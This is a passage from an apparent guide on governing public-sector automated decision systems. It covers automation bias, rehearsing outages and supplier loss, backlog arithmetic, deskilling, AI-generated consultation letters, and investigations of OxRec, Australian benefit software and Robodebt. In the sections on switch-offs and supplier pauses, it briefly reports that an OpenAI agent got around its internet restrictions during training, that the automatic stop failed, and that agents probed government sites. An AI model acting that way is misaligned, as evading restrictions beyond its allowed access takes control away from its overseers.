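Ziadeh and Knoche give reasons to doubt that people are always such poor overseers. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. In all four, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, and similar studies that did find automation bias found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers, who had a reason to hurry because they were paid by the task, and who had no stake or expertise in what they judged, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

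This comparison covers only about a dozen studies, which differed in other ways too. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will judge a system's output well. Green cites police in London who believed that facial-recognition matches were right three times as often as they were, and American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants.

The evidence as a whole does not support a claim as broad as Green's. Allegheny's workers improved on faulty scores, and the law students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. But both groups had the original records, time to read them and relevant training. HMRC's temporary staff lacked the experience to do the most important check. Oversight seems to depend on such conditions, and a law cannot create them just by requiring human involvement.

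Green's second argument is therefore stronger than his first. An agency can comply with a rule requiring a human reviewer whether the reviewer catches 5% of errors or 95%.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes a little further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty applies only to providers, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people to oversee the system, but competent people who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it.

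Green would let an agency adopt an algorithm for important decisions only after publishing evidence that the proposed oversight works and winning public approval. A seeded-error test could provide some of that evidence, but it would not settle his other objection, that governments should never use some tools, however well staff review the output.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking staff for a provisional decision before they see the advice looks promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved results, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Participants in the aircraft experiment also had to answer first, which may partly explain why so few of them followed wrong advice. But staff then have to think through every case themselves, so the software saves less time.

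Studies that Green cites found that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes made people trust wrong ones more. Links to the evidence may work better because a reviewer can check them. But Worledge and colleagues compared their assistant with no assistant, not with a version without the links, so it is unclear how much the links contributed.

Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when trainers explicitly tell staff to verify the system's output. The bias probably also depends on what managers tell staff about the value of their own judgement. This question comes up again with the Dutch probation service.

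Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for each override. Green lists this among the measures that still need evaluation. The requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes following the system easier than overriding it, even when the system is wrong. An office could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the system.

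Staff could also check fewer cases more carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks and the AI's known weaknesses.

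The study explored how participants experienced the work, so it cannot show that selective checking catches more errors. An office that tries selective checking should plant some errors among the cases staff are supposed to skim, because it would otherwise be unlikely to learn of mistakes in those cases.

An office can test any of these remedies by randomly choosing which staff use it and giving everyone the same seeded errors. It should repeat the test every year or so, since new staff may never have done the job without the software, and long use of AI may weaken the skills of those who have.

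## Rehearsing outages, manipulation and the loss of a supplier

An office whose caseworkers have never worked without the software can test whether they can do so by rehearsing its fallback procedure. Otherwise, it may find out only during an outage. Similar rehearsals can prepare an agency for a supplier that withdraws its product overnight, or for a public consultation overwhelmed by thousands of software-generated letters.

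### Three kinds of exercise

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the American standard for emergency exercises, distinguishes exercises in which people discuss what they would do from those in which they do it. An agency that depends on software needs both kinds, and eventually needs to run an exercise with the software turned off.

In a *discussion exercise*, often called a tabletop, someone describes an outage hour by hour to managers, caseworkers and the supplier, and asks each of them what they would do next. This takes an afternoon and puts nobody at risk. It can expose gaps in the plan, such as that the only person who may order a switch to paper is on holiday, or that the supplier's emergency number is in a file on the failed system. It cannot prove that staff can decide a claim on paper, because they only describe what they would do.

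CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, used this format in June 2024 for the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours working through how their organisations would cooperate and share information after a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. That left each expert less than five minutes of speaking time on average, which may be enough to establish who would call whom, but not how well any of the organisations would work without the system.

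In a *functional exercise*, staff do their jobs in real time on a copy of the software, while the organisers supply simulated claims, gauge readings and telephone calls. A flood service could rehearse a night when its gauges fail and the official who approves evacuations is asleep, and measure how many hours' warning residents would have had. The main weakness is that the copy may lack connections the live system has acquired.

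A *real switch-off* reveals those connections. The office turns off the live system for a fixed time and may discover that the letter printer, or a spreadsheet in another department, also depended on it. It also learns whether the off switch works. When one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet restrictions during training in September 2026, the company expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report, says this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

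Because a switch-off affects real applicants, the office should first run the other two kinds of exercise and fix any problems they reveal. The first switch-off can then be limited to one team for one hour on a quiet day, or in a dry week for a flood service. The software should be ready to restart, and a named person should end the exercise if, for example, an urgent claim has waited 30 minutes.

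The office can also leave the system running but hide its output from staff, then compare what staff decided with what the system would have advised. This version is safer, but it won't reveal hidden connections, because everything attached to the system still works.

### Running one

The steps are much the same for a functional exercise and a switch-off:

1. Set a few objectives that could turn out not to be met. "Test our resilience" cannot fail, whereas "all ten caseworkers are deciding claims on paper within an hour" can. The scenario card already contains the disturbance and the pass mark.
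2. Appoint controllers to run the exercise. They play everyone outside the office, such as the supplier and the applicants, and they can halt it. They also need an agreed phrase that means "this is a real emergency".
3. Write the messages that staff will receive, with a time for each and the response you expect. FEMA calls these messages "injects".
4. Station observers who neither work for the team nor wrote its plan. They record who did what and when, and do not help.
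5. Review the exercise with staff the same day, while they still remember why they did things, and then write a report.
6. Repeat whatever failed, preferably at a different time of day and with different staff.

These invented messages would suit a one-day exercise in a benefits office:

| Time | What the controllers do | What the observers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Stop the software responding | Who notices, and whom they tell |
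| 9:30 | Reply as the supplier: "We are investigating" | Whether anyone starts the fallback, or everyone waits |
| 11:00 | Telephone as a claimant with no money for food | Whether staff can find one urgent claim without the software |
| 14:00 | Restore the software with last week's data | Whether anyone checks the data before using it |
| 15:00 | Telephone as someone whose claim staff decided on paper that morning | Whether the decision has reached the system |

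Planners easily forget the last two messages because the outage seems to be over by then. But an office can do more harm by trusting a badly restored system than by working on paper during the outage.

The report should record strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions, as FEMA recommends. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) adds that each action should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, "from 1 March, the deputy manager can also order the switch to paper" is easy to check, unlike "improve communication", which meets none of these criteria. Publishing the report lets other agencies learn from it and makes it more awkward to ignore. CISA published *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), its review of a national cyber exercise.

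Without the last step, the exercise may change very little, which is Van Loo's complaint about American exercises.

### How long the backlog lasts

The most useful number from a rehearsal is how many cases a day staff can decide without the software. If an office receives 400 cases a day and staff can decide 150 by hand, the backlog grows by 250 a day and reaches 1,000 after a four-day outage.

When the software returns, the office can decide 450 cases a day. But 400 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 50 a day and takes 20 working days to clear. A four-day outage has disrupted the office for almost five weeks. In general,

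days to clear = days of outage × (new cases − cases decided by hand) / (capacity afterwards − new cases),

with all cases counted per day. Changing one number at a time shows where the office is vulnerable:

| Change to the example | Backlog | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| Staff wait half a day before starting by hand | 1,075 | 21.5 |
| Staff decide 200 cases a day by hand | 800 | 16 |
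| Overtime raises capacity afterwards to 500 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Illness cuts capacity afterwards to 410 | 1,000 | 100 |

Deciding 50 more cases a day by hand while the system is down saves four days, while deciding 50 more a day afterwards saves ten. An office that wants to recover faster might therefore do better to arrange overtime in advance than to design quicker paper forms. If its normal capacity only just matches the number of new cases, it will never catch up without extra help.

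The order in which staff handle cases after an outage determines who waits. If they always take the oldest case first, nobody waits more than about two and a half working days, but everyone who applies in the following weeks waits a little. If they keep up with new cases and use only spare capacity for old ones, most applicants notice no delay, but some who applied during the outage wait 20 working days. An office might pass a test of its average waiting time either way, so the pass mark should limit the longest wait.

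Neither order suits a claimant who has no food. If 30 of each day's 400 cases are urgent, staff working by hand can handle all 30, provided they can identify them. Where the software normally does the sorting, staff lose that ability when they lose the software, which is why the exercise includes the 11:00 message.

The figure of 150 is probably too optimistic if it comes from a short rehearsal. People can work hard for two hours, but by the fourth day they will be tired. They may also reach 150 by skipping checks, so an experienced colleague should recheck a sample of the paper decisions. Once the system is restored, someone has to type in the 600 paper decisions. If typing one in takes a tenth as long as deciding a case, this takes as much work as deciding 60 cases and adds more than a day to the recovery.

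### Whether staff still know how

Staff may also decide fewer cases by hand each year as they get out of practice. Some of the most direct evidence that people lose skills this way comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish centres. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI software, from the three months before it came into routine use and the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the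 researchers adjusted for other differences.

The fall is therefore hard to dismiss as random variation, but the software may not have caused it. The procedures were not assigned at random, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Doctors may, for example, have started to reserve the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, so that unassisted procedures were left with patients who seemed less likely to have them. The review found no other study that measured loss of skill directly, and treats this one as an early signal.

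A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied the question because evidence was still scarce. It used the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a simpler measure that Norway's national registry relies on.

A benefits office should measure changes in its own staff's accuracy rather than assume a six-point fall, because spotting a growth on a moving picture is a different skill from applying welfare law. Before introducing the software, the office can have caseworkers decide a set of closed cases whose right answers it knows, then repeat the test each year without the software, using new cases of similar difficulty. About 200 cases each time, or 20 for each of ten caseworkers, would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.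 An office that already uses the software can no longer measure a baseline from before its introduction, but it can still track accuracy from now on.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. In the invented office, each of ten caseworkers can decide 45 cases a day with the software and 15 without, so each decides 30 fewer on a day of working by hand. If everyone did this one day a month, the office would decide 300 fewer cases. That would reduce the number it could take on beyond its normal intake in 20 working days from 1,000 to 700. It is unclear whether one day a month is enough to keep people in practice, but the yearly test would help to answer that.

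### When the supplier withdraws

In an ordinary outage, everyone wants the system restored. But a supplier may also deliberately withdraw it, or a government may ban it, and then nobody can tell the office how long it will have to work by hand.

US federal agencies faced the loss of a supplier on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered them to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's demand for unrestricted military use. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that most agencies had to stop immediately. But MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that Trump also announced a six-month phase-out for agencies using the products "at various levels", and that it was unclear how broadly the order would apply.

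The effects were quick. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, ended an agreement that had made Claude available to all three branches of government. The GSA also removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule. Satter and Rozen reported for Reuters that by 2 March the departments of State, Treasury and Health and Human Services were also giving up Anthropic's products and, like the Pentagon, moving to rivals such as OpenAI.

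Then a federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA withdrew its announcement and made Anthropic's models available again (GSA, 2026). An agency that had complied promptly could have dismantled its tools, started on a replacement and regained access to the original models, all within a month.

It is unknown whether any member of the public waited longer for a decision as a result. Several of the uses Axios lists, such as research at national laboratories and planning a rover's drive on Mars, would not have affected anyone's claim.

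OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a supplier may also stop for safety reasons. Business Standard reports that the company paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models after its agent got around the internet restrictions. An agent that handles benefit claims would need both inference, which means running a trained model, and tool use, which means letting the model search, run code or operate other software.

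Read literally, those words could include the public's use of these models, but it is unclear whether customers lost service. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI resumed training and "internal" inference on 1 October, which suggests that the pause applied to the company's own use. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that work on customer-facing products continued during an earlier pause, announced in August. Public users therefore probably kept their service both times, although none of these reports confirms it for September.

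The September pause lasted from Friday 25 September to the following Thursday. If it had stopped a public office's software, the office would have lost three or four working days, about as many as in the backlog example. OpenAI set conditions for ending the pause but no date. The company also expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), so agencies that depend on its models have good reason to rehearse a pause that does interrupt their software.

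An exercise on supplier loss should begin with contradictory instructions, since agencies received them in February. One message could order staff to stop today while another mentions six months. Observers then note who decides which message applies and how long the decision takes.

Staff should next list everything that has to stop. This is hard because a product from one company may run on another company's model. Before the exercise, the office should write to its suppliers to ask whose models their products use, since an answer may take weeks.

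The third task is to bring a substitute into service. A different language model is a new system, even if it accepts the same instructions, so the office should rerun its stored test cases before relying on it. If that takes ten working days, the invented office accumulates 2,500 cases and needs 50 more days to clear them. Testing a substitute in advance and keeping the results up to date would avoid most of this delay. The substitute should not depend on the same company, and it needs its own fallback. Some agencies moved to OpenAI in March, and OpenAI halted some of its own work twice before the end of September.

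Finally, the controllers should announce that the original supplier is available again. An office that deleted its settings has to rebuild them, and one that kept them still has to check whether the model changed during the interruption.

### A consultation with 20,000 extra letters

Software used by outsiders can also disrupt a public body. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five to reject two proposed rules. The rules would have required manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission furnaces and water heaters, reaching 90% by 2036, with surcharges on gas models, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site.

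Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, a number its spokesperson called unusually high in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Public records and district staff confirmed this.

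A comment written by software can still be genuine if a resident who dislikes the rules used the program to word the objection. The important question is whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send anything, and environmental groups have asked officials to investigate. We also can't conclude that the comments defeated the rules, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board adopted them, and appliance makers and gas utilities had lobbied against them for months.

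An agency can rehearse such a flood on a copy of a closed consultation. Suppose the consultation received 500 genuine comments, and the organisers add 20,000 that they have generated. One of the 500 is from a plumber who points out that the new heaters do not fit in most of the city's older flats. If staff read 200 comments chosen at random, the flood reduces their chance of seeing the plumber's from 40% to about 1%. If a language model summarises the comments instead, the observers check whether the summary still includes the plumber's point.

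A filter for machine-written text would not help much. If it removed 95% of the added comments, 1,000 would remain, twice as many as the genuine ones. If it also wrongly removed 5% of the genuine comments, 25 people would be excluded, perhaps because they had used software to correct their English.

Writing to a sample of the senders works better but still leaves uncertainty. Suppose staff contact 100 people, of whom 28 confirm that they sent the comment, 12 deny it and 60 do not reply. The share who never agreed could then be anything from 12% to 72% of the sample. The exercise should test how staff report this result to the board, since "12% were fake" and "only 28% were real" would both be misleading.

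The agency can protect itself more easily by not treating a consultation as a vote. Staff can group the comments by argument and report each argument once, with the evidence for it. A suitable pass mark is that the briefing written after the extra letters are added contains every argument from the earlier briefing, including the plumber's, and gives none of them more weight because of those letters. If board members still ask how many people were for and against, staff should explain in the briefing why the numbers are unknown.

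## Investigating a failure after it has happened

Some failures are harder to notice than an outage or a flood of letters. The Dutch probation service used a risk tool for about seven years without noticing that its software had two formulas swapped. Investigators of such a fault have to establish how the system went wrong, why nobody noticed, and whom it affected.

### Seven steps

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the program, its settings, the data, the logs and the staff instructions before anyone repairs anything. For a language model, also save the exact instructions, the documents it drew on and the text it produced. The same question may get a different answer tomorrow, and the supplier may retire the model.
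2. **Build a timeline.** Include changes in the law, staff and workload as well as software updates, and note what people knew on each date. Otherwise it is easy to blame someone for missing a sign that became clear only later.
3. **Recompute past outputs.** Run real past cases through a corrected version and compare the results with what staff saw.
4. **Find out when the fault began and who could have seen it.**
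5. **Ask why each governance mechanism missed it.**
6. **Trace the people affected**, starting with those for whom a correction can still make a difference.
7. **Repair** the decisions as well as the software, and add the failure to the tests that the team reruns after every update.

The fourth step can be quick if the agency has kept its old versions. Suppose a benefits tool handled a case correctly in January and gets it wrong now, 64 updates later. The investigator runs the case on the version halfway between, and the result shows which half of the updates contains the faulty one. Halving the range each time finds that update in six runs, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. But the cause may not be an update. HMRC's travel match went wrong partly because different people were using it.

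On the first day, someone also has to decide whether to keep using the system during the investigation. This decision is much easier if the agency has already rehearsed a fallback.

### Two formulas the wrong way round

OxRec uses 13 multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime within two years. Researchers at Oxford University developed it from data on Swedish prisoners. Dutch probation officers fill it in for every suspect or offender on whom they advise prosecutors and courts, about 44,000 times a year. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a general risk counts as medium from 30% and high from 50%.

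The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the tool between January and October 2025. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* lists three faults in the software:

- It used the formula for people in detention on those who were not, and the other way round. This made the risk too low for people in detention and too high for everyone else.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained.
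- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the general risk score, which made drug users' risk too low.

The inspectors compared the program with the formulas OxRec's developers had published. Version records, the code and the design documents showed that all three faults dated from the tool's introduction in 2018.

Two further problems came from the way the probation service had adapted the tool. The original OxRec uses severe mental illness as a factor, but the Dutch version treated everyone as having none, so people with psychosis scored too low. The original also uses migration background. The service dropped this factor because using it would have breached the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination. It instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight that a migration background normally carries, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

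The Inspectorate stated that it had not judged OxRec's scientific quality, and the three coding faults were in the service's own software. It is less clear who was responsible for the adaptations, because the developers supplied the 30.75% figure and adjusted the tool for Dutch use.

### Was a quarter of the advice wrong?

To measure the effect, the Inspectorate created every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, once with the intended formulas and once as the service's software did. The two scores were never exactly the same, but most pairs fell in the same risk category.

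| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reported the 21% for general reoffending as "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The simulation does not support this because it counted combinations of answers instead of people, so a combination that describes hundreds of clients a year counted as much as one that describes nobody.

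This could even reverse the direction of the error. In an invented tool, 750 of 1,000 possible combinations describe people in detention. A fault puts 20% of these in too low a risk category and 24% of the other 250 in too high a category. Overall, 15% of the combinations get too low a category and 6% too high, much as in the Dutch simulation. But if only 250 of 1,000 real clients are in detention, and the fault affects each group at the same rates, 5% of clients get too low a category and 18% too high. It is therefore also unproven that OxRec mostly underestimated risk for real clients.

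The 21% also depends on the choice of baseline. The simulation compared the Dutch software with the original OxRec, including its question about migration background, so some of the 21% reflects differences from a tool that the service could not lawfully use. The Inspectorate explains that the right way to remove a question is to retrain the model without it, which changes all the other weights. Nobody has done this, so it is not known what a correct and lawful score would have been.

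An investigator could improve on the simulation by recomputing the scores of real clients, correcting one fault at a time. That would show how many people each fault affected and which repair matters most. The Inspectorate says the service could have retrained the tool with the client data it had collected since 2018. If that data includes the answers to the 13 questions, recomputing the scores should take little time.

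### Looking beyond the root cause

The obvious explanation is that a programmer mixed up two formulas. Investigators using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the companion to STPA, treat that mistake as the beginning of the explanation, whereas investigators looking for one root cause could stop there and recommend swapping the formulas back.

A CAST analyst draws a diagram of who controlled whom at the time of the failure. For each person or organisation in it, the analyst asks what they should have done to prevent the harm, what they did instead, and why that made sense to them with the information they had. The analyst then looks for problems that affected several of them, such as poor communication or gradual changes in how people worked, and recommends changes to the control structure.

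The Inspectorate used its own assessment framework instead of CAST, but its findings supply much of the material for such an analysis.

| Who | What they did | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Software staff | Put the formulas in the wrong places | Enough tests to catch the mistake |
| Directors of the three probation organisations | Arranged no regular checks of the tool | One person or body responsible for algorithms |
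| Trainers | Told officers to take the tool seriously | Any sign that the software was faulty |
| Probation officers | Reached the same risk category as the tool in 78% of cases | The weights behind the score, and often any news of whether the person reoffended |

The last row probably explains most of the delay. A forecaster finds out within days whether a river flooded, but a probation officer often never learns whether a client committed another crime, and so can't tell whether the score was wrong. The service valued OxRec partly as a substitute for this missing feedback.

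Training made it even harder for officers to trust their doubts. A training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that officers who judged a risk to be medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium, and adjust their judgement accordingly. OxRec's own accuracy was modest. If we pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, a coin toss would identify the reoffender 50% of the time. OxRec gave that person the higher score 68% of the time in a Dutch validation study, compared with 75% in Sweden.

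The screen showed officers the score immediately before asking for their final judgement. An office that wanted an independent opinion would ask for it before showing the score, as in the experiments on provisional decisions. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and some of the five the Inspectorate interviewed said this was certainly possible. Others said the tool counted as much as their own assessment, or that it meant they had to think less.

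The 78% agreement rate is not enough to tell whether officers caught the errors. Officers departed from the tool in 22% of cases, so if the category was wrong in 21% of real cases, they could have corrected every error or none. Nevertheless, the Algorithm Register's entry for OxRec states that there is always meaningful human intervention. The service last edited that entry on 16 February 2026, after the Inspectorate had published its findings.

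### What earlier checks looked at

Before the Netherlands adopted OxRec, its developers validated it on Dutch data and found that it overestimated risk, so they lowered everyone's score. That study tested the formulas, but the fault was in the program that was supposed to apply them. An agency needs a separate check that its software gives the same answers as the model in the validation study.

Such a check can be simple. A tester invents a client, enters the answers twice, once with the client in detention and once without, and checks both scores by hand against the published formulas. This would probably have exposed the swap before the tool was used on a real client. The Inspectorate found no problem in the code of the three other risk tools it examined, which officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Those tools add up whole points that officers can see, so a mistake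 would have been easier to notice.

The service had another opportunity to check OxRec's arithmetic in 2020, when Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, warned that the tool's neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity. The minister, Dekker (2020), answered parliament's questions by saying that the score reflected socio-economic status. The service said that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. Both answers concerned which facts the tool should use, and nobody checked the arithmetic. The Inspectorate later found that neither the minister nor the service had explained why the score could not be a proxy for ethnicity, and that the service had taken no steps since 2020 to measure or prevent discrimination.

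A legally required privacy assessment might have prompted someone to look at the tool more closely. The service had done one for its advisory work as a whole but had not mentioned algorithms in it.

CAST takes many interviews, and people may not talk freely if they expect to be punished. Analysts can also explain everyone's behaviour so sympathetically that nobody is held responsible. One safeguard is to end the analysis by naming who is responsible for making each change. Searching for the immediate cause is still useful because it is faster, and an agency should not leave a known fault in place while analysts study its culture.

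### Repairing one fault can expose another

The second fault on the Inspectorate's list did no additional harm because the first one cancelled it out. The software treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained, which by itself would have given them the wrong formula. But the first fault had swapped the formulas, so these people got the right one.

Correcting only the swap would have made this group's scores wrong. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the findings, reports that the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and had made "some adjustments" by then. It does not specify whether those adjustments included the six-month rule. Before releasing a repair, a team should rerun cases the system got right as well as those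 it got wrong.

The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, seven months after the Inspectorate told the service's directors about the first findings. At the usual rate, officers would have filled in the tool about 25,000 times in those months, some of them after the swap had been corrected. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, told parliament that the service needed the time to agree new working methods and did not think it responsible to pause earlier.

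Officers now make the same structured assessment without OxRec, and the service suggests having a colleague check it. Seven months seems a long time for a fairly modest change. The service may have had good reasons, such as the number of staff to instruct, but a tested fallback would have let it choose between pausing the tool quickly and repairing it quickly. Without one, it kept using a tool it knew was faulty. The government intends to bring OxRec back once the improvements are complete, and expected to report on them to parliament in autumn 2026.

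### What the scores did to people

The Inspectorate did not examine whether the wrong scores changed officers' advice or judges' decisions, but there is reason to think that some did. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note to the state secretary, acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. A university study of probation assessments found that OxRec and criminal history influenced officers' final judgement most, though it did not find the tool decisive. However, a spokesperson for the judiciary's council said in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* that judges weigh all the facts and that this advice is only one of them.

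In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government knew of anyone who had provably received a harsher sentence because of an algorithm. The government answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie*). This is weak evidence that nobody received one, because nobody had traced the cases. The government says tracing them would not help, since no one can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a correct score.

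The effect of errors on decisions is probably hard to establish in any individual case, but the average effect is easier to estimate. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that hotline workers saw with recalculated ones, which showed how the workers had responded to the errors. Dutch investigators could do the same if the service kept the answers.

The repair of autumn 2025 allows a second comparison, between cases from before and after it. Two people who gave identical answers, one just before the repair and one just after, got different scores only because the software had changed. If officers rated 40% of detained clients as high-risk in the three months before the repair and 48% of similar clients in the three months after, the software would be the most likely explanation, especially if the share rated high-risk stayed the same among people whose scores the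 repair did not change. Investigators could then make the same comparison for the courts' decisions, but they would need more cases because judges consider many other things.

An investigator trying to find the people affected could begin with published judgments. The Inspectorate found 97 that mentioned an OxRec score, all for general reoffending. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so there must be more. For each judgment, the investigator would recompute the score and see whether the category changes. People placed in too high a category who are still in detention or under supervision should come first, because their lawyers can still ask for a review. For people placed in too low a category, the service could check whether their current supervision is adequate.

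### A law that changed when the software did not

A system can become faulty when the law changes and its software does not. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits, and its software could cancel a payment automatically. In 2022 parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. The software kept cancelling payments without that step from April 2022 until July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, a trade-press account of an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government.

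IDM puts the number of job seekers affected at 9,642, but this may be a misprint for 964 with a footnote number attached. The Ombudsman's own report is the better source for the figure.

The employment department and Services Australia, which runs the benefit system, shared responsibility. Neither updated the software, and their quality assurance did not find the unlawful cancellations in over two years. IDM does not explain why. The checkers may have compared each cancellation with the system's rules, which the software was following correctly. They would have had to compare those rules with the new law to find the fault.

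For the same reason, investigators need to be careful when they recompute decisions. If they rerun the cancellations on the old specification, every one will look correct, so they have to judge each against the law in force on the day. Even then, they can't calculate the right answer, because the law required an official to use discretion and no official had done so. Some people's OxRec scores were in the right category by luck, and those people may need no remedy. In the Australian case, however, every affected job seeker was denied a step that the law guaranteed, including those whose payments an official would have cancelled anyway.

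The employment department paused cancellations in July 2024 after its secretary, the most senior official, learned of the problem. It began to review each case and pay compensation, and promised not to restart automatic cancellation until the software complied with the law. The Ombudsman made seven recommendations, including annual legal training for staff and better consultation when a change in the law affects automated systems.

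An easy way to prevent this kind of fault is to keep a list of which section of the law each automated step depends on. When parliament amends a section, a lawyer and a programmer look up the steps that depend on it and decide together whether to change them or switch them off. They should do this before the amendment takes effect, because any automated decision made after that date may otherwise be unlawful.

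### Robodebt and the warnings that leaders dismissed

The leaders of Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, had plenty of warnings, so a faster alarm would not have helped much. From 2016 the scheme used administrative data to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan traces its errors to the assumption that people's income was stable. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Those earnings average $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits.

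Compliance staff raised problems in early 2016, and that December the Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme. An Ombudsman's investigation, two Senate inquiries and a series of tribunal cases followed. The scheme ended only in 2020, after a federal court had ruled it unlawful. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero, and the government agreed to a $1.8 billion settlement.

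Moynihan attributes the delay to political pressure and to what managers chose to measure. The managers judged the scheme by gross savings, so a false debt that someone paid counted as a success. If a person did not answer the letters, the system recorded the debt as accepted. It also treated clicking "Next" at the bottom of a long web page as admitting to the overpayment. The records therefore made the scheme look more accurate than it was. An investigator should always check what a person had to do for the records to show that the system was wrong.

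### The failures side by side

| Failure | Fault | Detection delay | Who found it | From warning to halt | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC's travel match | Staff suspended payments without first checking payroll | About ten weeks | HMRC | About two weeks | Human review, monitoring |
| OxRec | Formulas the wrong way round | About seven years | The Inspectorate | About seven months | Software testing, regular validation |
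| Targeted Compliance Framework | Software did not follow a new law | Over two years | Not reported by IDM | Not reported by IDM | Quality assurance, review of legal changes |
| Robodebt | False assumption about income | Months | Staff and people with debts | About four years | Managers' response, appeal |

The detection delay for Robodebt is debatable. Leaders who could have stopped it received the warnings within months, but may not have believed them.

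The total harm depends on how long a fault goes unrecognised and how long the system stays in use after that. If OxRec's use in earlier years was close to its recent level, officers filled it in about 300,000 times before anyone recognised the fault, and then another 25,000 times before the pause. Better testing would have saved far more people from a wrong score than a faster shutdown. In the case of Robodebt, a faster shutdown would have prevented more harm than better testing.

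In the table, errors that cost people money also seem to come to light sooner than errors in a score. A parent whose Child Benefit stops will phone. A suspect who sees "medium risk" in a report has no way of knowing that it should be "low", and one whose score is too low has no reason to complain. But Australia's job seekers lost money too, and that fault lasted over two years, perhaps because they assumed the law allowed this.

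### Failures that nobody investigates

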